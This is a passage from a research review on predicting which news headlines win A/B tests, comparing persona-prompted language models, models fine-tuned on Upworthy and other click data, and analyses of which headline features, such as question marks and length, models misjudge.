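where φₖ is the persona's general weight, e(x) is the pair's embedding, μₖ is the centre of the persona's cluster and τ sets how much similarity counts. A persona derived from headlines about politics can therefore have more say on a political pair. Jung and An fitted the weights, along with an error rate for each persona, to 800 past pairs.

This mixture was right on 71.0% of the 600 pairs, a respectable score for Sonnet, but the personas may not be the reason. Sonnet scored 69.5% on almost the same set of pairs with ten solved pairs in the prompt and no personas, and the 1.5-point difference is well within the noise. The mixture also had solved pairs in its prompts, plus weights fitted to clicks. Running it without the persona descriptions would show what the personas add, but Jung and An did not do this.

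*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for personas. The Amazon researchers built 935 personas from anonymised browsing and purchase records from a shopping site. A language model turned each record into a profile with a likely age and income, attitudes to price and brands, and a summary of past purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played each customer and rated two versions of a design from 1 to 10. The benchmark has 40 A/B tests of visual designs, 20 scored by CTR and 20 by subscriptions. The researchers left out tests whose real outcome was too uncertain.

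| Prompt | Answers per test | CTR tests right, of 20 | Subscription tests right, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full personas | 935 | 15 | 16 |
| The same personas, demographics only | 935 | 13 | 6 |
| One generic shopper | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| No persona | 1 | 9 | 13 |

The full personas beat the generic shopper by a wide margin, but the generic shopper answered only once per test, while the personas answered 935 times with the two designs in random order. A single answer can depend on which option comes first, as Sonnet's answers on headlines show. Benomar and colleagues did not run the fair test, which would ask the generic shopper 935 times as well, so their result does not clearly contradict Maiorano.

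The comparison with the demographics-only personas is fairer, since both versions had 935 answers. Without the shopping behaviour, the personas picked the winner in two fewer CTR tests and ten fewer subscription tests. This suggests that a customer's past purchases helped to predict subscriptions and that age, income and education alone did not. It also fits Maiorano's result, because that panel was based mostly on demographic facts.

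The data seem to help most when they come from a similar setting. With personas built from film reviews, the model predicted 13 of 20 CTR tests and 12 of 20 subscription tests correctly. With personas built from a public set of shopping records, it predicted 14 and 18, about as good as with the researchers' own data. However, each test changes accuracy by five percentage points in samples this small, and Benomar and colleagues chose the best question format on the same 40 tests that they report. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 with that format lowered the share of tests predicted correctly from 78% to 60%.

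Maiorano's study also differed in format, because its personas rated one headline at a time. When Benomar and colleagues showed their personas one design at a time, the ratings predicted the winner in only 17 of the 40 tests, compared with 31 when the personas saw both designs. Maiorano's panel might therefore improve if its members compared headlines side by side. But the generic reader also rated headlines one at a time and still beat the panel, so the format cannot fully explain the panel's results.

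Taylor (2025), in *I Cloned 2,000 Hacker News Users to Predict Viral Posts*, based 1,903 personas on people who comment on Hacker News, a technology forum. The personas distinguished top stories from flops 60% of the time. The headlines belonged to different stories, so this was not an A/B test, and Taylor argues that a few early votes can decide whether a story succeeds, whatever its headline.

Jung and An gave Sonnet 5.5 lists of articles that individual readers had seen on Microsoft News and asked which article each reader clicked. It was right 28.7% of the time, compared with about 22% for guessing. When the prompt added the last ten headlines the reader had clicked, accuracy rose to 38.1%. Adding this history made no difference when Jung and An asked which article had the highest click-through rate among all readers.

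A headline test measures how all readers respond, so information about individual readers would help only if the sample of individuals resembled the whole audience. Upworthy's archive contains no reader histories, so it cannot supply such a sample. A newspaper that records its subscribers' clicks could build a panel of personas from them and compare it with a generic reader on the newspaper's own headline tests. Both should give the same number of answers and see the headlines side by side. None of these studies made that comparison.

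## How much does training on past clicks add, and does it carry over to other audiences?

When Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B which headline it would click on, it picked the winner in 53.7% of Upworthy's clearest headline pairs. After they trained the same model on the results of earlier tests, it picked the winner in 86.5%. The training took 43 minutes on one Apple computer.

The methods researchers have used to train click predictors differ in how much of the language model they change and in which part of the click records they are meant to match.

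### Fitting a formula to the text

The simplest predictor doesn't use a language model. Jung and An counted the words and two-word phrases in each headline, counting rare ones more heavily, and fitted a logistic regression to 4,928 past pairs. The regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the first headline of a pair beat the second. It picked the winner in 69.4% of the later pairs.

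A word-count classifier treats "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated, so it can't apply what it has learned about one to the other. Embeddings reduce this problem. When Jung and An fitted a logistic regression to the difference between two headlines' embeddings, pair accuracy rose to 74.7%.

Those embeddings came from a small model built for comparing sentences. Jung and An also fitted a logistic regression to the numbers that Qwen3-8B computes internally when it processes a headline, without changing the model. This reached 81.3%, so the model held a lot of information about which headlines get clicked, although its answers were hardly better than guesses. Jung and An also tried correcting the answers afterwards, by fitting a formula to the model's answers to two questions (which headline it would click on, and which had the higher CTR), but this reached only 56.1% and did not recover that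 information.

### Training the language model itself

Fine-tuning goes further and adjusts the model. Jung and An fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in four ways, and the fracking test shows how they differ.

In CTR regression, the model reads one headline at a time and predicts how its click-through rate compares with the average for its test. Jung and An measure the rate as log((c + 0.5)/(n − c + 0.5)), where c is the number of clicks and n the number of impressions. Adding 0.5 keeps the logarithm defined when a headline gets no clicks. For the three fracking headlines, subtracting the test's average from each value would give targets of −0.34 (water supply), −0.10 (Un-Fracked) and +0.44 (Yoko Ono).

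A pair classifier reads two headlines from the same test and answers A or B. Jung and An trained it only on pairs with a statistically significant difference, and showed it each pair in both orders so that favoring one position would not help it. The fracking test would supply only one such pair, the Yoko Ono headline against the water supply headline. The classifier would learn nothing from the runner-up or from the size of the winner's lead.

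Click-share matching gives the model all three headlines in a lettered list and trains it to assign each letter a probability close to that headline's share of the test's click-through rates. Here the shares would be 22%, 29% and 49%. Jung and An adapted this method from research on survey answers, where the shares are the proportions of people who chose each answer.

The fourth method fits the recorded clicks and impressions directly.

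### Separating the headline from its story

For the click-count method, the model reads a single headline and a question about whether the reader would click or skip. The headline's score, ℓ, is the amount by which the model favours "click" over "skip" as its next word. Jung and An then predict the click-through rate of headline j in test i as

rᵢⱼ = σ(αᵢ + ℓ(hᵢⱼ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. The term αᵢ stands for the appeal of the article and is the same for every headline in the test.

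Training looks for the scores that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. If each impression has the same independent chance r of producing a click, the logarithm of the probability of c clicks in n impressions is, apart from a constant,

c log r + (n − c) log(1 − r).

This is the binomial log-likelihood, which Jung and An sum over all headlines. Headlines with more impressions affect the total more, which makes sense because their click-through rates are less noisy.

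The article term matters because some stories attract more clicks whatever the headline. Ye and colleagues report a second Upworthy test in which a headline beginning "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother" drew 41 clicks from 4,080 impressions, or 1.00%. It lost to a headline about a cartoon, which had 2.89%, but still did well above the 0.72% of the fracking runner-up. A model fitted to raw click-through rates would rate the "Hey Dude" headline above the fracking one, even though readers may have cared more about its story, or a different crowd may have visited that day.

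Each test has its own α, so the model can attribute the higher click rates in the second test to the article. If training raised the scores of both headlines in that test by the same amount, a lower α would cancel the change exactly. Therefore, only differences between headlines in the same test can improve the fit, and random assignment makes those differences a fair measure of the wording.

At low click-through rates, σ(x) is close to eˣ, so the predicted rate is roughly e^α × e^ℓ. The Yoko Ono headline's recorded rate was 2.2 times that of the water supply headline. To match that ratio, its score ℓ would need to be about 0.8 higher, since e^0.8 is about 2.2, regardless of how many readers care about fracking.

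Training alternates between finding the best α for each test from the current scores and adjusting the language model to improve the scores. A new test has no clicks from which to find α, but α isn't needed to choose a headline because it is the same for all the candidates.

Jung and An also show why the click-count method resembles click-share matching. When rates are low and the headlines in a test have equal impressions, the log-likelihood with the best α is approximately

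−C × KL(q ‖ p) + constant,

where C is the test's total number of clicks, q the observed click shares, p the predicted shares and KL a standard measure of how far apart two sets of shares are. Click-share matching minimises the same KL but counts every test once. The click-count method counts the fracking test 68 times and the "Hey Dude" test 161 times.

It is unknown how much the article term improves accuracy. Jung and An tried to measure this by replacing the separate terms with one shared by all tests, and pair accuracy fell by 34 points. But the training did not converge, so they don't treat the drop as a measure of the term's value.

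### What each method scored

| Predictor | What it was fitted to | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | Winners of past pairs | 69.4% |
| Embedding classifier | Winners of past pairs | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, CTR regression | Each headline's CTR relative to its test | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, pair classifier | Winners of all significant pairs | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, click-share matching | Shares of the click-through rates in a test | 86.5% |
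| Qwen3-8B, click counts | Clicks and impressions | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, click counts | Clicks and impressions | 83.2% |

All the scores are for the same 2,892 pairs. Opus 5.5, one of the strongest commercial models, scored 72.1% when asked to pick the winner, which is between the scores of the word-count classifier and the embedding classifier. After training, Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion weights, beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points.

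Before running the click-count model, Jung and An planned to compare it with the best of the other methods, which was click-share matching. The click-count model led by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.0, so the two are not distinguishable. When Jung and An repeated the training from different random starting points, the average lead shrank to 0.4 points.

Training on the size of a win seems to help. When Jung and An trained the click-count model only on which headline won, its pair accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

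With the click-count method, doubling the model's size from 4 billion to 8 billion weights changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, a difference that could be chance. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, scored 88.4%, about a point above Qwen3-8B.

The amount of click data mattered more. Click-share matching scored 77.8% when trained on a random quarter of the tests (about 1,900), 84.5% on half and 86.5% on all 7,500. The embedding classifier gained only about one point over the same range.

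In Ye and colleagues' study, fine-tuning raised Llama-3's top-1 accuracy by about four points, from 42.78% for a regression on its embeddings to 46.86%. The fine-tuned model scored only slightly higher than a regression on OpenAI's embeddings (46.28%), but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning because it involves two different language models. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3 to predict raw click-through rates, with no correction for the article.

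In a footnote, they report fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service to pick the winner from a list of headlines. It reached 48.82% top-1 accuracy, the highest in their study. The predictions for the evaluation tests alone cost $71.77, compared with $0.29 in total for the embedding approach and about $3 for fine-tuning Llama-3.

### A small model that barely beat guessing

Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to pick the winning headline from a list, and its top-1 accuracy was 35.70%. A small neural network that predicted click-through rates from embeddings scored 42.79%.

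They call their data proprietary, but it is probably Upworthy's. They evaluated on 3,263 tests, the same number as in Ye and colleagues' evaluation set, and named both the dataset and the model after *LOLA*. They could easily have obtained the data, because DDDOH's GitHub page *LLM_News*, which hosts the *LOLA* code, links to a processed copy that anyone can download.

If the tests are the same, the embedding result is in line with Ye and colleagues' embedding regressions, which scored between 40% and 46%. The fine-tuned model's score is strangely low, less than three points above the 33.0% that Ye and colleagues give for guessing.

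Sirsat and colleagues suggest that the model failed because it was too small and because it favoured clickbait when readers preferred informative headlines, but they give no figures for the clickbait explanation. Size can't be the main reason, since Jung and An's model with 0.6 billion weights did well on the clearest pairs, although they don't report its top-1 accuracy. Having to answer with a letter or number doesn't explain the failure either, because Jung and An also trained a pair classifier of the same size that answers A or B, and it beat every model they prompted without training.

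Other differences in the training seem more likely to matter. Sirsat and colleagues trained their model only on which headline won each test, so a narrow win counted as much as a large one and the order of the losers didn't count. They don't report how many tests they trained it on, and they don't mention shuffling the headlines, though small models often choose by position. In about 2% of tests, the model named an option that wasn't on the list. Shuffling the lists and training on click shares would be an easy way to find out whether the training method was at fault.

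### Do the clicks have to come from experiments?

Most publishers have far more records of articles that ran with a single headline than experiments. These records include how many people clicked, but not how another headline would have done. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) used the Upworthy archive to estimate how much worse a predictor is when it learns from such records instead of experiments.

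Loghmani trained one predictor on pairs of headlines from the same test, and another on a single randomly chosen headline from each test, with its result but no competing headline for comparison. Both predictors used Pythia, an open language model with 12 billion weights, and Loghmani evaluated both on 8,387 headline pairs from real tests.

The predictor trained on experiments had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.82, and the one trained on single headlines had 0.74. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

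Upworthy's average click-through rate varied from month to month. A predictor trained on single headlines can learn this variation as an effect of wording, for example by scoring a topic higher because it was in the news during a month with high click-through rates. Loghmani's prompt included the date, which made the monthly pattern easy to learn. The predictor ranked headlines best when Loghmani restricted its weights so strongly that it lost much of this pattern.

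The missing comparisons may not account for the whole gap of 0.08, though. Loghmani trained the second predictor on only about 26% as many headlines as the first, and trained it to predict a rate rather than pick a winner. In Jung and An's study, cutting the data to a quarter lowered the click-share model's pair accuracy by 8.7 points but the embedding classifier's by only one. Loghmani's predictors seem closer to the embedding classifier, because they fit a formula to numbers from a language model, so the smaller dataset may have reduced their accuracy only a little. Training both on the same number of headlines would show how much the difference in data contributed to the gap.

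A publisher's real records could also be worse for training than the ones Loghmani simulated. Loghmani chose which headline to keep at random, but editors choose headlines deliberately. If they put their best writing on stories they expect to be popular, it will be even harder to separate the headline's effect on clicks from the story's.

### Headline tests at other publishers

Jung and An's evaluation tests come from the seven months after their training data ends. Their smallest click-trained model's monthly pair accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 87.2% over that period, with no steady decline. A larger model, Qwen3-8B trained by CTR regression, also worked on kinds of headline missing from its training data. When Jung and An removed every pair containing a question headline from that data, the model was just as accurate on pairs that contained one. Removing headlines with numbers lowered its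 accuracy by about two points, which could be chance.

But these later tests still come from one American publisher, whose readers came mostly from social media and whose writers had their own style. Its archive ends in April 2015. Ye and colleagues warn that readers' preferences may have changed since then, and advise publishers to retrain their models on recent data.

*Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) is an older study that covers far more publishers. It used tests run through Chartbeat, a company that sells audience statistics and headline testing to news sites. Chartbeat's customers ran about a million tests between April 2015 and April 2020. The researchers removed tests that were not in English or had no clear winner, which left 140,918 from 293 websites. All of these ran on home pages or section pages, so the readers were already on a news site and choosing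 what to read there.

Hagar and colleagues described each headline with up to 1,212 features, including its length, its parts of speech, how closely its words related to surprise or conflict, and the average of its words' embeddings. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its top-1 accuracy was 56.6% overall.

| Headlines in the test | Guessing | Random forest | Repeated tests with the same winner |
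|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 56.4% |

Most of the predictive power came from the embeddings. The only individual words that helped were "here" and "this", as in "here's why" and "this is how".

An accuracy of 61% on two-headline tests is lower than the 69.4% that Jung and An's word-count classifier achieved on Upworthy pairs, even though both studies kept only clear results. Headlines at ordinary news sites may be harder to predict than Upworthy's. The Chartbeat tests also used one model for 293 audiences, and Jung and An scored only the clearest pair in each test. The Chartbeat model also used an older method that averages the embeddings of separate words and so loses their order. Fine-tuning a current language model on the Chartbeat tests would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

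The last column of the table comes from cases in which a site, or several sites with the same owner, tested an identical set of headlines more than once. Hagar and colleagues treat these figures as a rough upper limit for any predictor that sees only the headlines. For two-headline tests, the real limit is probably higher than 74%. Suppose the better headline wins any given run 85% of the time. Two runs would then have the same winner about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a predictor that always chose the better headline would be right 85% of the time. If each case had two runs, the limit would be between 74% and 85%, depending on how much the closeness of the contest varies between tests. A random forest scored 61%, well below even the lower figure.

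### News readers, videos and tweets

Jung and An also used three datasets unrelated to Upworthy to compare asking a model with training it. They trained a new copy of Qwen3-8B on each dataset, so the results show whether the method works elsewhere, but not how a model trained on Upworthy would do with other audiences. They did test that kind of transfer across platforms, but cut the test from the paper.

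| Dataset and information given | Items | Guessing | Sonnet 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND news clicks, headlines only | 1,000 | 22.1% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| MIND, with the reader's past clicks | 1,000 | 22.1% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| MIND, the same with new readers | 3,000 | about 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| KuaiRand watch time, captions only | 1,000 | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| KuaiRand, with the viewer's history | 1,000 | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
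| MicroLens likes, title and category | 942 | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| MicroLens, with descriptions of frames | 942 | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

In MIND, a set of Microsoft News article lists from late 2019, Sonnet had to identify the article each reader clicked. When both models were given the reader's past clicks, Jung and An could not confirm any benefit from training. On the new sample, the trained model scored half a point below Sonnet. The task differs from a headline test because the articles are about different subjects, and a reader who clicked on three football stories will probably click on a fourth however its headline is written. Microsoft's software had also chosen the articles for each reader, so the clicks partly reflect its choices.

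KuaiRand comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that inserted randomly chosen videos into people's feeds. Jung and An took two videos that the same person saw on the same day and had models predict which one that person had watched to the end or for more than 18 seconds. No model given only the captions did much better than chance. This may be due more to the captions than to the training, since viewers decide whether to keep watching from the video itself. Adding the viewer's history improved Sonnet's predictions by about six points but did not help the trained model, which apparently did not learn to use it.

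Training helped most on MicroLens, where the task is to predict whether a video is in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. Some of this success had little to do with wording, since a formula that used only the video's length scored 68.6%, close to the trained model's 71.8%. But when Jung and An trained and evaluated on videos matched for length, the formula did no better than chance and the trained model scored 15 points higher.

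They then tested the models on 200 new videos. With titles alone, the trained model scored 68.0% and Sonnet 59.0%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Adding descriptions of four frames from each video raised the trained model's score to 78.0%, while Sonnet's stayed about the same at 58.0%. Sonnet therefore seems to have been limited more by not knowing what this audience liked than by a lack of information about the videos.

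PersuasionBench, a benchmark built from company tweets, is closer to headline testing because it compares different wordings of similar messages. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and found about 1.6 million pairs from the same account that had similar content and were posted within 45 days of each other, but received very different numbers of likes. For evaluation, it set aside all the tweets from some accounts, along with tweets from after a certain date, so the benchmark includes companies whose followers the model has never learned about.

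According to Jung and An, GPT-4o picked the more-liked tweet in 60% to 62% of pairs after seeing ten examples, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained on likes picked it in 76% to 81%. Training helped about as much as it did on Upworthy. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn something about wording that holds for more than one audience.

Comparing likes on two tweets is still weaker evidence than a headline test. The tweets were not assigned to random groups of followers, so one may have received more likes because a celebrity shared it or because the company had just launched a product. Singh and colleagues checked for one such problem and found no significant relationship between the time separating two tweets and the difference in their likes. They also left out news accounts. Likes are public, so people may privately click on things they would not want to be seen liking.

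Publishers would be safest training a model on their own tests, but few have enough of them. Jung and An's click-share model needed about 1,900 tests to reach 77.8% accuracy on Upworthy pairs, while the median website in Hagar and colleagues' data had run 19. A site with so few tests would have to use a model trained on other publishers' readers. Hagar and colleagues trained one model on many publishers, but they divided the tests at random, so the larger sites had tests in both the training and the evaluation data. Evaluating the model on websites excluded from training, as Singh and colleagues did with accounts, would show how well it works for a new publisher.

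## Which headlines do the models misjudge, and in which direction?

Suppose a publisher tests 100 pairs of headlines, each a question against a statement, and the question gets more clicks in 30 of them. Two models each pick the wrong headline in 30 pairs, so both have a pair accuracy of 70%. The first model has the same error rate whether the question or the statement won. It picks 21 questions that lost and misses 9 that won, so it picks 42 questions. The second model errs only by picking questions that lost, so it picks 60, twice as many as the readers did.

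The first model overrates some question headlines and underrates others, so its errors partly cancel. Combining its picks with those of other models can remove more of the errors. The second model's errors all favour questions, and if the other models also favour them, combining the picks changes little. A publisher who followed the second model would run many question headlines that get fewer clicks than the alternatives.

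### What raised clicks in the real tests

Researchers have used the Upworthy archive to estimate how particular features of a headline affect clicks. They measure a feature with software, then compare headlines within the same test. Upworthy showed each headline to a random group of readers, so comparing two headlines is fair. But its writers chose the words, so a headline containing "awful" may differ from its rivals in other ways, and adding "awful" to another headline may not have the same effect.

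In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson and colleagues counted emotional words in the headlines of 12,448 tests. In a headline of average length (15 words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Among negative emotions, words linked to sadness raised clicks, words linked to fear lowered them, and words linked to anger had no clear effect. Length had a larger effect than negativity, with about 4% higher odds of a click for a headline one standard deviation longer, compared with 1.5% for one standard deviation more negative words.

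Counting words is a crude method because it ignores context. "Pretty" was the second most common positive word, and it counts as positive in both "a pretty child" and "a pretty awful day." But Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other word lists.

Numbers written in digits had one of the larger effects. Jung and An report that Peters, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) found that digits raised Upworthy's click-through rate by 5.2% after controlling for other features. *News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"*, a preprint that appears to report the same research, also reports a 3.6% increase at the Washington Post.

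Simple wording helped only slightly. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) scored headlines on how common their words were, how easy they were to read, how informal they were and how many characters they had. They then compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test to see whether a bigger gap in simplicity went with a bigger gap in clicks. The correlation was 0.055 at the Washington Post and 0.022 at Upworthy, so the gap in simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the click gap at the Post and 0.05% at Upworthy.

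Shulman and colleagues also compared ordinary readers with professional writers, about half of them current or former journalists. Ordinary readers chose simply worded headlines more often than complex ones, but the writers showed no preference. When the writers tried to pick the winners from six pairs of Washington Post headlines, they got 3.09 right on average, no better than guessing. This is more direct evidence about professionals than the contests on web pages, though with only six pairs, a few unusual ones could have affected the score.

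Vagueness can help or hurt. Many publishers believe in the "curiosity gap", a headline that withholds something so that readers click to find out. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias rated headlines by how concrete their words were, on a scale where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. They found that the effect of concreteness depended on the other headlines in the test:

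- In the vaguest tests, their model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a vaguer one.
- In the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one.

Upworthy's headlines were more often too concrete than too vague. More concreteness significantly lowered clicks in the range that covers 51% of the tests, and raised them in the range that covers 9%. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias point out that readers who visited a site known for clickbait may have liked vague headlines more than most readers do.

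The broadest of these studies, *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025), tested many headline features suggested by earlier research and by advice for headline writers. It found that the features affected clicks overall, but not always in the direction the research and advice predicted. A model that learned this advice from its training text could therefore misjudge which way some features affect clicks.

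### How question headlines fared

Jung and An checked which headline features their models favoured. For each of the 2,892 pairs in their evaluation, they recorded whether a question mark appeared only in headline A, only in headline B, or in both or neither. They then correlated this difference with the headline each model picked and, separately, with the headline readers clicked more. A positive correlation means that headlines with the feature tended to win. They repeated this for six other features, using the difference in word counts for length.

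| Feature | Readers' clicks | Qwen3-8B, asked | Opus 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, click-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" or "your" | −0.010 | +0.018 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| "I", "me" or "my" | +0.109 | +0.048 | +0.064 | +0.106 |
| Question mark | −0.174 | +0.075 | −0.072 | −0.165 |
| Digit | +0.111 | +0.070 | +0.121 | +0.117 |
| Negation | +0.035 | −0.054 | +0.002 | +0.044 |
| Length in words | +0.118 | +0.151 | +0.171 | +0.160 |
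| Emphasis | −0.030 | +0.046 | −0.024 | −0.045 |

Question headlines did badly with readers. The correlation of −0.174 understates the effect because only 725 of the pairs contain a question mark. If exactly one headline in each of those pairs was a question, the question won about 33% of the time. On the same assumption, Qwen3-8B picked the question about 57% of the time before click training and 34% afterwards, and Opus 5.5 picked it 43% of the time. If some pairs had two questions, all these percentages would be further from 50%.

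Opus 5.5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B both wrongly predicted that a Batman headline ending in "What gives?" would win, but Jung and An chose that pair of headlines partly because only the loser had a question mark.

Before click training, Qwen3-8B was asked which headline it would click on as a reader. When the prompt instead asked which headline got the higher CTR, the model still favored questions, and the correlation between question marks and its choices rose from +0.075 to +0.101. The new prompt did remove its apparent bias against negation, where the correlation went from −0.054 to +0.030, close to the +0.035 in the real clicks. The wording of the prompt therefore explains the error on negation but not the one on question marks.

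The click-trained version in the table is the pair classifier. Like the untrained model, it was asked which headline it would click on. Its correlation of −0.165 is within the 95% interval for the real clicks (−0.208 to −0.140). The other predictors that Jung and An trained on clicks also penalised question marks, including the one that only counts words and phrases.

Jung and An's CTR-regression model was just as accurate on question headlines when its training data contained none, so it could learn to judge them from statements alone. It may have learned about something other than the punctuation. For example, Upworthy's questions may have lost because they were vague, and a model can learn from statements how readers respond to vagueness.

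The penalty may not apply to other publishers either. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list five earlier results on question headlines. Questions reduced interest or reading in two of them, increased clicks in one, had effects in both directions in one, and had no clear effect in one.

### Is Opus 5.5 biased or just inaccurate?

Opus 5.5's choices correlated negatively with question marks, as the real winners did, but less than half as strongly. This gap may come from random errors rather than a bias towards questions, because the model picks the wrong headline in 28% of pairs and random errors pull every correlation towards zero. Random errors can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, so they don't explain the untrained Qwen3-8B's preference for questions.

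To allow for Opus 5.5's random errors, Jung and An added random errors to the embedding classifier, which is trained on clicks and has a pair accuracy of 74.7%, until it was only as accurate as Opus. Reversing about one pick in twenty would be enough, and would shrink the classifier's question-mark correlation from −0.161 to about −0.144, still twice Opus's −0.072. The difference of 0.072 has a 95% interval of 0.034 to 0.112, so Opus seems to give question marks less weight than an equally accurate classifier does.

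Jung and An also report a simpler comparison, which gives a different answer. If a predictor has pair accuracy *a* and its errors are unrelated to a feature, its expected correlation with that feature is

(2*a* − 1) × the correlation in the real clicks.

If Opus 5.5's errors were random, its correlation would be (2 × 0.721 − 1) × (−0.174), or −0.077. Its actual correlation is very close, at −0.072. Its accuracy on pairs that contain a question headline is also consistent with random errors, at 72.0% compared with 72.1% overall.

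The two results are compatible because the embedding classifier relies heavily on question marks. Its correlation is −0.161, while a predictor that was equally accurate but made its errors at random would have a correlation of only −0.086. Opus 5.5 apparently relies less on question marks and more on other cues, and it judges questions no worse than other headlines. A publisher using Opus would still run more questions than readers prefer, but the same would be true of any model that made as many errors at random. The evidence for a harmful bias is therefore much stronger for the untrained Qwen3-8B than for Opus.

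The comparison with the blurred classifier was exploratory, since Jung and An added it after they had seen the correlations. They tested both models on all seven features and corrected for the number of tests. Four of the 14 differences were significant: Qwen3-8B on question marks, negation and length, and Opus on question marks. Two more were so close to the threshold that randomness in the calculation could have determined whether they passed. The result for Opus comes from a single run, and memorized Upworthy data could have affected its picks.

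The three models that Jung and An asked both as readers and about CTR (Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the instruction-following Qwen3-8B) also missed most of the penalty for question marks. In those 2,292 pairs, readers' clicks had a correlation of −0.185 with question marks. The models' answers had correlations between −0.061 and +0.061 for both questions, so their answers had little relation to question marks. The difference from a blurred classifier was significant in four of the six cases. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one model, though all of this evidence comes from the same publisher.

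### Leaning too far in the right direction

Longer headlines tended to win, and most of the models overestimated this tendency. Headline length had a correlation of +0.118 with real clicks, compared with +0.171 for Opus 5.5's predictions and +0.160 for those of the click-trained Qwen3-8B. When Sonnet 5.5 was asked about CTR on the 2,292 pairs, the correlation was +0.222, about twice the real figure for those pairs (+0.112).

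A model can exaggerate a preference even when it has correctly learned what readers favor. Suppose longer headlines win 55% of the time and a model knows nothing else about what readers like. Its best strategy is to pick the longer headline every time, even though the shorter one wins 45% of the time. A model that knows more will rely less on length, but its picks can still follow length more closely than clicks do, because the winner also depends on luck and on details the model misses. Click training corrected Qwen3-8B's reliance on question marks but, for this reason, left it with an exaggerated preference for length. A headline writer trained to score well with this model might learn to add words that readers don't want.

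Jung and An's seven features leave out much of what affected clicks in the real tests. They include negation (words like "not"), but they don't cover simple wording, concreteness, or the negative emotion that Robertson and colleagues measured. The comparison therefore can't show whether prompted models undervalue sad headlines, for example, or overvalue vague ones.

Sirsat and colleagues say their model favoured clickbait, such as "You won't believe this...", but they give no counts, so we can't tell whether it did so more often than chance. If their data came from Upworthy, their claim is also hard to reconcile with Aubin Le Quéré and Matias's finding that more concrete wording lowered clicks in about half of the tests.

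### Why would a model favour questions?

Jung and An see the preference for questions as a sign that models, when asked, reproduce what people say they like, which can differ from what people click on. This is plausible because language models learn from text that people write, and people may complain about clickbait and then click on it. But Jung and An acknowledge that they didn't survey readers, so they can't say whether people's answers would differ from their clicks in the same direction as the models' answers do.

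One earlier result counts against their explanation. Scacco and Muddiman (2019), one of the experiments that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list, asked 2,057 people to rate how likely they were to read an article. Question headlines lowered the ratings by 0.03 on a five-point scale. The effect is tiny, but if people say they are slightly less interested in question headlines, a model that copied what people say should not favour those headlines.

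Another possibility is that the models learned from advice on writing headlines. Some publishers believe that questions make readers curious, and a model's training text probably includes guides that recommend them. This would fit Banerjee and Urminsky's finding that such advice can be wrong about the direction of an effect. Sirsat and colleagues suggest that the amount of sensational writing on the web caused their model's supposed bias toward clickbait, but they didn't test this.

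Asking a group of readers to choose between the same pairs would help separate these explanations. If the readers also chose question headlines more often than Upworthy's audience clicked on them, the models could be copying stated preferences. If only the models did so, a likelier source would be headline-writing advice or some other part of the training text. But today's readers may have different tastes from Upworthy's audience in 2014.

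### Headlines written by models

Publishers may also want a model to compare its own headlines with ones written by people. People wrote Upworthy's headlines before today's language models existed, so a model's accuracy on the archive can't show whether it favours machine-written text. A model could judge two human headlines well and still rate every machine-written headline slightly too high.

Feroz and Kunst (2026) found in *Can AI debias the news?* that news rewritten by language models was more acceptable to readers across party lines, but that the models overestimated how well the rewriting worked. Jung and An cite the study as evidence that simulated readers overstate the effects of rewriting a headline. Overstating a real improvement would not by itself make a model pick the wrong headline, but the model would pick wrongly if it also predicted an improvement where the rewrite made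 no difference or did harm.

A publisher could check for both problems by A/B testing human headlines against machine-written ones and having the model predict the winners. If the model picked the machine-written headline in 70% of the tests and readers preferred it in only 50%, the model would be favouring machine-written headlines. The machine-written headlines should come from several models, because the predicting model might favour text from the model it is based on without favouring machine-written text in general.

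## Can predicted clicks replace or shorten a live test?

If a model's errors are systematic, a publisher could measure them on past tests and correct new predictions. Persson and colleagues worked out when corrected predictions would be good enough to replace the live test. Other researchers keep the test and use predictions to show weak headlines to fewer readers.

### When a corrected prediction would be enough

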